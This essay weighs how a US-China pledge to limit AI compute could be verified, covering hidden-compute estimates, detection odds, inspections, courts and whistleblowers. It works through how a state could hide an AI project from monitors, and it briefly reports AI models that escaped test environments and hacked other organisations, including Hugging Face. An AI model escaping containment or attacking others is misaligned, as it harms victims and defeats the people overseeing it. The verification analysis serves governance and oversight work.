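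A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which it must then get rid of. Party officials can give the building an innocuous name and order the grid company not to disclose its power use, but satellites can still photograph the cooling equipment. Analysts might then be able to tell that a facility uses 100 megawatts without knowing what it is.

Chip tracking will probably get weaker as Huawei's chips replace Nvidia's, since outsiders already struggle to estimate Huawei's output. MIRI acknowledges this problem but still considers production easy to monitor, which might be true if there were inspectors in the factories.

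### How much compute China could hide

The most detailed public estimate comes from the AI Futures Project. The project assumes that Beijing competently diverts chips starting a year before a deal begins, and that the United States enforces its side of Plan A well. Under those assumptions, it gives an 80% chance that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents when the scenario came out.

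In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so 1.5 million is about 0.75% of the total. It is also more than half of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use today. The median doesn't include the chance that someone finds the project once it is running.

Other figures from the same plan differ. In the main storyline, the covert project has only about 500,000 H100e. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario, the two governments trace all but 1.5% of existing chips. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain, so the median is best treated as a considered guess.

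The percentages give much smaller numbers for a pledge signed now. Epoch AI puts its median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e at roughly 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. Between 0.1% and 1.4% of that is

22,000 to 310,000 H100e.

A MIRI researcher's guess for a different agreement is similar, at 10,000 to 500,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Even 10,000 H100e could reach the hypothetical ceiling of 10^25 calculations within a month. The AI Futures Project's 1.5 million H100e could in principle do 1,900 times that many calculations in a year.

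A project that large would need a lot of electricity. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, so 1.5 million would draw

15 × 130 megawatts ≈ 2 gigawatts,

about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. Newer chips need less. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use perhaps 40% less electricity for the same computing power, which would bring the total to around 1.2 gigawatts, and chips made in 2028 should do better still. Huawei's recent chips use more than Nvidia's.

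A single two-gigawatt site would be one of the largest data centres in the world, and foreign analysts would notice its construction. Beijing could instead spread the machines over 150 sites of 13 megawatts each. By late 2025, illegal bitcoin miners in China were using more than two gigawatts in total. Slow connections between sites would make it hard to train one huge model, but much AI research consists of small experiments. Early research that MIRI cites found that about two-thirds of recent advances in AI methods took less than 10^22 calculations to develop, which sixteen H100s could do in 18 days.

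The danger from a hidden project depends on whether the declared projects keep advancing. In Plan A they do, with hundreds of times more compute, and Astral Codex Ten reports that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. A strict ceiling would stop the declared projects from advancing, so a hidden one could overtake them. In a discussion of the scenario, a co-author at the AI Futures Project conceded that a secret project with 100,000 chips might matter if the world had dismantled its chip industry, though it wouldn't matter much under Plan A.

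Hidden chips also wear out, and replacing them would give chip trackers another chance to detect the project. A commenter in the same discussion thought that most chips fail after about five years, but nobody seems to have good data on how long they last.

### What finding nothing would prove

Suppose the Americans think there is a 30% chance that China is cheating, and a year of searching finds nothing. As with the earlier searches for a Chinese AGI project, the result means little unless the search was likely to succeed. With an 80% chance of detecting a real project, the probability of cheating falls to

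(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%.

With only a 30% chance of detection, it falls to

(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7) ≈ 23%,

so the search has told them very little.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much Party control matters. Suppose chip records have a 40% chance of exposing a large project and satellites have a 60% chance, but each has only a 10% chance of exposing a small one. Suppose also that human sources, whistleblowers and interviews together have a 50% chance of exposing a project where staff can talk freely, and a 15% chance under Party control. All these numbers are invented, as is the 30% starting point.

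| Project | Can staff talk freely? | Chance that some layer finds it | Chance of cheating if nobody finds anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | 88% | 5% |
| Large | No | 80% | 8% |
| Small | Yes | 60% | 15% |
| Small | No | 31% | 23% |

Silencing staff would barely help Beijing hide a large project, because chip records and satellite images would probably expose it anyway, but it would halve the chance that a small project is discovered. Party secrecy is therefore most worrying for projects of perhaps 10,000 to 50,000 H100 equivalents. Whether projects of that size are dangerous depends on how much compute an advanced model needs at the time.

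The table assumes that the layers fail independently, but a single good cover story, such as a state supercomputing centre with real customers, might fool both the satellite analysts and the inspectors. On the other hand, the longer a project lasts, the more likely it is to be discovered. With a 31% chance of discovery each year, it would have about a one-in-three chance of staying hidden for three years.

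Real searches also turn up ambiguous evidence. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, an American team inspected the site in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. A suspicious building in Inner Mongolia could cause a similar dispute, and China might refuse an inspection even if the building were harmless.

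### Inspections that reveal too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that countries sign so few arms-control agreements because the access needed to check compliance also exposes weaknesses that the inspecting country could exploit in a war. For some weapons, any access that would reassure the inspecting country would also endanger the inspected one. Daley applies this explanation to AI.

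AI data centres are a difficult case for inspectors because one cluster may serve a chatbot company, an intelligence agency and the army. To confirm that a training run stayed below a compute limit, inspectors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they connect and how busy they are. From that they could also work out how fast China can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings do military work. Beijing would have an extra reason to worry because the inspectors would come from the country that restricts its chip supply.

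Better technology might not make detection easier. Daley describes a cycle in which AI gets better at drawing conclusions from inspection data, so the inspected country hands over less of it. The other side becomes less certain, its politicians demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. Daley proposes designing each check to show only whether the country is complying, and letting that country see exactly what the inspectors collected. Daley admits that it is still conjecture whether this would work against a determined state.

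The negotiations over a nuclear test ban show how a dispute like this can end. Both sides knew that seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban on underground tests would need on-site inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures, and they never resolved either disagreement. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

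Neither quota would have been much use without other evidence. If 100 places look suspicious and one hides a violation, seven random visits have a 7% chance of finding it and three have a 3% chance. If intelligence narrows the list to ten, the chances rise to 70% and 30%. An AI pledge would involve the same trade-off, so a country with good satellites and spies could accept fewer inspections.

### Where trust comes back in

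Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that any such system would still require the two governments to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring devices, the inspectors, the rules of evidence and whoever settles disputes. Friedman thinks China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure but badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure about military sites.

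The point about first declarations is the most damaging to Plan A, because the AI Futures Project's own estimate of hidden compute assumes the cheating starts a year before the deal. Inspectors who arrive later can count the chips in declared buildings, but they can't easily work out how many officials removed beforehand. Starting to track chips before any negotiation would help. The United States could track Nvidia's chips alone, but it would need China's cooperation to track Huawei's.

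Friedman is less convincing in treating the remaining need for trust as a category error, because verification can still be worthwhile if it reduces the trust a deal requires. Friedman accepts part of this and supports smaller steps such as crisis hotlines and limited access to declared civilian clusters.

Even good evidence might not settle how to respond. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts a breach with a missile launch, which radar can detect within minutes and which each side knows the other can see. Signs of a dangerous AI project might consist of a disagreement among experts, and the critique faults Plan A for having no procedure to resolve it before one country threatens to destroy the other's data centres. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal.

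### Chinese views on verification

Chinese scholars who write publicly about verification tend to support it in principle but object to American control over it. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, argues that it is a mistake to wait for trust before cooperating. Dong proposes repeatable third-party tests, records that show any tampering, and cryptographic methods that prove a fact about a model without revealing the model. Dong writes that checks should be continuous and jointly designed, on the assumption that states may try to evade them.

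Dong says Beijing sees standards built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University objected in similar terms to compliance rules that Washington defines alone. Although his essay otherwise criticises American policy, Dong concedes that an open safety pledge from China gives Washington little reassurance without outside verification.

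Dong's proposals mostly concern models that developers have disclosed. They would help inspectors check DeepSeek's next release but not find an army laboratory that Beijing hadn't declared. Dong doesn't discuss whether China would let foreigners look for one, which is a much more sensitive question.

Chinese and Western scholars have started studying verification together. On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint study of what the two countries could verify and where the limits lie. They argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which China and the United States can cooperate. None of these scholars can commit the Chinese government, but their work shows that Chinese scholars can discuss verification openly with Americans.

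China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since accepted hundreds of international inspections, including at commercial chemical plants. So the Party can accept foreign inspectors in factories when the same rules apply to every member country. However, those inspections were routine checks of declared sites. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice search of a suspicious site, but no member has ever done so.

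### The tools available in 2026

Some of the technology for checking declared data centres now exists in prototype. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by the engineering company Amodo, describes a pilot the company is building on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Devices on the network cables copy the data that pass between machines, and a second system repeats some of the calculations to check whether the results match what the operator reported. The paper also describes a testbed run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the monitoring equipment and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Monitoring one rack is much easier than monitoring a data centre with 100,000 chips whose operator wants to cheat.

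Astral Codex Ten forecasts that the tools will be ready in one to two years, though its author has recommended grants to organisations building them. But Friedman points out that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

Two newer proposals from the same circle are more modest. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to research and how much to customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) found that basic audits of this kind aren't robust enough to verify a slowdown. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors.

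Even a 6% error in the audits could let a company with 500,000 H100e conceal its use of 30,000 H100e, enough to perform 10^25 calculations in ten days. The audits also wouldn't cover compute that the auditors don't know about. Lifland identifies such undisclosed compute as the way around almost any limit on AI research.

If Beijing and Washington agreed to stop AI training this month, they would have to rely on older methods to verify it. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a pause would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. A shutdown would be fairly easy to verify at the largest sites, because a data centre without power doesn't give off heat. But it would also stop the chatbots, business software and scientific work that share those machines, so both governments would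 probably accept it only in an emergency.

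## American openness compared with Chinese enforceability

Inspectors can't look everywhere, so each side of a restraint pledge would also depend on what the other country's courts, journalists and employees revealed. Events since 2025 support only part of the common claim that the United States is easier to monitor than China but harder to hold to a pledge. According to this claim, American companies sue the government and their staff talk to reporters, while Chinese companies do as officials tell them and keep quiet about it.

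| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a lab to stop? | The Commerce Department can block a release, but has no clear power over training | Officials can pressure any company, but no rule deals with training |
| Can a court block the order? | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Who would learn of a breach? | Outside evaluators, reporters and Congress, unless the work is classified | Regulators, if they look |
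| Can an employee speak safely? | Often, to American officials | Perhaps to Beijing, not to foreigners |
| Can a later leader reverse the policy? | Yes, usually in public | Yes, and perhaps in secret |

### Who can order a lab to stop

In June 2026 the US government took two leading AI models off the market in a day. Another company had reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and officials had tried unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pause the release of Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic said it had to cut off all customers to comply, and did so that night, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

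This was about as fast as Chinese app stores removed Didi, but the legal basis was improvised. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced) in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. The models stayed on American servers, and Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that it is unsettled whether letting a foreigner use one counts as an export. Lutnick let trusted partners use Mythos again after two weeks. He later lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

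The letter restricted access to the models but did not restrict training. Anthropic's American engineers could have kept using them to build the next model, just as a Chinese company can keep using a model that the CAC hasn't registered. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused some training in July, after their models broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, but they largely restarted it once they had strengthened their safeguards.

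President Trump's executive order of 2 June officially makes testing voluntary, asking developers to let the government test powerful models 30 days before release. According to Sheehan's *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), Trump had cancelled a version with a 90-day period because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. In practice the programme has become stricter. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes it as a secret "de facto licensing system", under which OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

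Both governments can stop a release, but neither is known to have ordered a company to stop a training run. China's advantage is that its officials don't need to find a suitable law first.

### What a court could change

An American company can challenge a government order in court and win. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure. Even a court order that only temporarily blocked the government from enforcing a pledge could give a company time to finish a forbidden training run, which might take only a month.

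A treaty limiting AI might not bind American companies, although Dodge and Hochberg assume that American law would make them obey such a limit. The Supreme Court ruled in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties have no force in domestic courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A president who signed a pledge without such a law might be unable to enforce it.

The same courts offer some protection against cheating by the state, because a company that can refuse a government order can also refuse to join a forbidden project. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation. In September an appeals court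 upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

The case shows that refusing can be expensive and that judges may side with the government on security. But Anthropic kept its terms and argued its case in public. DeepSeek seems very unlikely to do the same in a dispute with the Chinese army.

### Who would learn of a breach

American law requires only limited disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. But according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose July's most serious incident, in which its unreleased models attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

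OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and state attorneys general opened investigations. But unlike an attack on another company, a forbidden training run has no victim who might notice it.

Outside evaluators might notice a broken pledge. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In November OpenAI made agreements with four evaluators, including METR, and can also ask them to delay publication. These arrangements are voluntary, but the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

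Company filings help less. Anthropic reported in its stock-market listing filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its new code in September, which gives outsiders some evidence of how far it has automated its research. But 10,000 H100s cost perhaps $300 million, and a purchase that size could go unnoticed in the accounts of a company that spends tens of billions on computing.

Congress can ask more specific questions. In early December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, about chips that a company called Megaspeed had diverted to China. Huang said he hadn't known. No Chinese legislator could question Alibaba's chairman in a hostile public hearing about where the company's chips went.

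The American government is much less open about its own part. In September a coalition ranging from the Center for American Progress to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity asked Trump to publish the framework for reviewing frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some details might have to stay secret, but not the standards or the structure. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the framework was still unpublished in October, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered. China publishes its registration rules, so it is more open on this point.

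In China, the information mostly stays with the regulators. The CAC receives test results for every public chatbot, but an independent newspaper can't investigate whether the tests were honest or what a company keeps in its laboratory. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) reports that censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools and articles that warned AI would lower the quality of creative work. Complaints about scams and job losses can still circulate. Foreign reporters do find things out, as they did with the RTX Pro 6000D order, but their sources take much greater risks than an American official who talks to Axios.

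### Beijing's reasons to distrust Washington

Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post arguing that Washington must first prove its rules are "equally effective against its own companies". The post called for third-party audits and an investigation of companies like Anthropic. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already mostly met this demand, citing the state investigations, the restrictions on Mythos and an Illinois law that requires independent audits.

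That seems too generous. The Illinois audits don't start until January 2028, and Chinese officials can't judge a federal framework they aren't allowed to read. On 8 September, Bessent also said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American companies remain unbound because Washington wants them to be.

Beijing also has reason to worry about classified American projects. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' calls from telephone companies, and from 2006 it did so under orders from a court that meets in secret. USA Today reported on the collection in 2006, but the government acknowledged it only in 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders. Congress ended the bulk collection two years later. Private American companies had followed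 secret instructions for more than a decade, despite a free press and independent courts.

A national superintelligence project would probably use too much electricity to hide, but a cluster of 10,000 chips at a military laboratory might go unnoticed, so American openness gives Beijing little assurance about projects of that smaller size.

### What employees can safely report

SB 53 protects employees who report activities that they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger or break the law. A federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend protection nationally, but Congress hasn't passed it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found that the bill could leave out both evaluators whom companies hire to test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI laws. Leaving out evaluators would be a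 serious gap, because METR's staff at Anthropic might be among the best placed to notice a breach.

In practice, American AI researchers already speak quite freely. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed July's petition on pacing the industry after their employees signed it. Chinese researchers have good reason not to try something similar. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised a national cyber-identification scheme and the surveillance it would allow, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account.

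American protections cover reports to American authorities, not to a treaty partner, and they don't give anyone a right to publish classified information. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, to more than five years in prison for sending a news site a classified report. China's penalties are far harsher, but an engineer who disclosed a secret project in either country would risk prison.

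### What a later leader could undo

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump scrapped an order that had required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, according to an AFP story in Aletihad (2026). Seventeen months later he signed his own order on testing. Senator Mark Warner welcomed it but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled", according to Newsday. Policy may shift again in January, when the Democrats take control of Congress.

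State laws are more durable, though in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can also abandon a treaty. Trump took the United States out of the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, after giving Russia six months' notice.

China's leaders also reverse policy, although they look steadier because Xi has no term limit and faces no competitive election. They eased the technology crackdown and the H200 restrictions when these became too damaging. They could abandon a pledge by telling only a few officials, and continue to praise it in public. The United States is probably more likely to withdraw in any given year, but its withdrawal would be less dangerous to China, which would at least know to stop complying.

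### Open Chinese models and closed American ones

China's government is harder to see into than America's, but this is less true of its AI labs. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights and papers on how they trained them, while the most advanced American models are closed.

DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, gives enough detail for a rough check of the compute. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes

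6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 calculations.

DeepSeek also reported using 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip for the Chinese market that calculates about as fast as an H100. At full speed the chips could have done

2.79 million × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 calculations.

The model size, token count and chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 imply that its chips ran at about a third of their top speed, which is plausible. Anyone can download V3 and confirm its size. We have only DeepSeek's word for the token count and chip-hours, but they are consistent with each other. OpenAI, by contrast, withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute from its report on the model, though it had published much more about GPT-3 in 2020.

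This openness would help a treaty partner estimate how much compute a Chinese lab needs to reach a given level of ability, and therefore how small a hidden cluster could be and still matter. Author lists would also help the partner track important researchers.

But DeepSeek publishes only what it chooses to, after training has finished. Its reported training cost for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments. The Institute for Progress considers public disclosure about AI development minimal for both open and closed models. Open weights don't reveal an unreleased model or an army laboratory. The draft export rules also show that Beijing could restrict releases.

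American developers are more open about risks than about methods. They publish risk frameworks and safety test results, which few Chinese developers do. DeepSeek's paper is more useful for checking a ceiling on compute than a long safety report that omits training compute.

### Sheehan's argument about regulation and progress

American opponents of binding rules often argue that regulation would hand the lead to China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment replies that China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and has largely caught up with the United States in that time.

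The 2023 rules on generative AI slowed companies at first. Some waited months for approval, and others gave up on chatbots and turned to industrial uses. China's best models were far behind when the rules took effect, but its leading companies were soon producing competitive ones. Sheehan thinks talent, capital and computing power matter far more than policy, and he doesn't claim that regulation caused the improvement. He notes that American companies have since regained some of their lead because they have more capital and computing power.

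He also credits Beijing's way of regulating, which was to issue narrow rules quickly, revise them often and leave many details to technical standards that companies helped write. Officials who had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 learned from repeated meetings with developers, which made enforcement faster and more reasonable.

Sheehan provides good evidence against the claim that any binding rule means losing to China, but much weaker evidence that a restraint pledge would sacrifice little progress. China's rules left developers free to train whatever they liked, while a ceiling on compute is supposed to slow some development. Nobody knows how fast China would have moved without its rules, either.

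The United States could copy the regulatory part of China's system. China has shown that a government can build up registration, testing and a staff of experienced regulators without wrecking its AI industry. If the United States did the same before agreeing to any ceiling, it would have the means to enforce one.

Sheehan himself doubts that a binding agreement is possible now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and talks to the other about how. The talks wouldn't require trust, because officials can often tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger. That seems right, but a government that understands a danger well can still run a secret project.

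### Whether the trade-off is inherent

American nuclear regulation suggests that a government can be both open and able to stop a company. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom power plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed shut for two years. The commission had inspectors based at the plant and clear legal power to close it, and it kept a public record of its decision.

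Openness can also help Beijing enforce its rules. Automatic air monitors made it harder for cities to lie about smog, and the government published the readings. The Party has its own reasons to want better information when a company or city is deceiving it.

The trade-off is much harder to remove for state secrets. A government that let its engineers expose a forbidden military project would give up some control over military secrets in general, which neither Washington nor Beijing would do lightly. Unlike Beijing, Washington is constrained by courts and elections that it can't suspend.

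### A statutory power to stop training

Congress could fix much of the American weakness by passing a law, though its early attempts would have given up some openness in exchange. A Senate draft in September combined a power to block unsafe models with a clause overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The July version of the House's FRONTIER Act did much the same. This exchange was a political choice, since by December Congress had three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws.

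The July version of FRONTIER is the most useful to test, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes its emergency power in detail. The Commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing and go to court. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

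That would be a far firmer basis than an export-control letter, but it wouldn't enforce a compute ceiling:

- A company could exceed the ceiling without creating an imminent catastrophe, and the secretary would have no grounds to act.
- The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the imaginary ceiling. The regulator could raise that threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it.
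- Keeping one model stopped for ten years would take about 40 findings.
- Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so the power wouldn't reassure Beijing about a classified project.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, makes the related complaint that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar problem, since its possible triggers include at least ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a model that evades shutdown, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

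The SAFE AI Act comes closer because it would let a Commerce Department centre limit how fast capabilities grow or the "inputs" to developing frontier models, which could include compute. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three December bills, but it is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of it would take effect only after 18 months. To carry out a pledge, Congress would need to add a rule that exceeding the agreed ceiling is grounds for an order, with no need to prove danger.

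### A protected reporting channel in China

China could let AI engineers report suspected breaches directly to a central office, bypassing their company and the local government. The State Council endorsed a similar idea in September 2019, when it called for large rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations. That December Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about a SARS-like illness, and police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. They withdrew the reprimand in March 2020, after he had died of Covid. Li hadn't used an official channel, so his case doesn't show that one would fail, but engineers deciding whether to report would remember it.

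A channel for reporting violations to Beijing might work well against companies that evade a pledge, because Beijing would want the reports. It would be useless or worse if the state itself were cheating. An engineer on a forbidden state project would be reporting it to the people who had ordered it, and they would learn which of their staff might talk.

To help with state cheating, a copy of each report would have to go to a joint office of the two governments, and Chinese law would have to state that sending one isn't espionage or a leak of state secrets. Even then, many engineers wouldn't believe it. Suppose the channel closed only a third of the gap in the earlier invented example, where human sources had a 15% chance of exposing a project under Party control and a 50% chance where staff could talk freely. Their chance would rise to about 27%, and the chance that some layer of detection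 exposed a small project would rise from 31% to

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.73 ≈ 41%.

That is a useful gain for a change that needs no new technology. Beijing would surely ask for the same access to American engineers, including those with security clearances, and Washington would find that almost as hard to accept.
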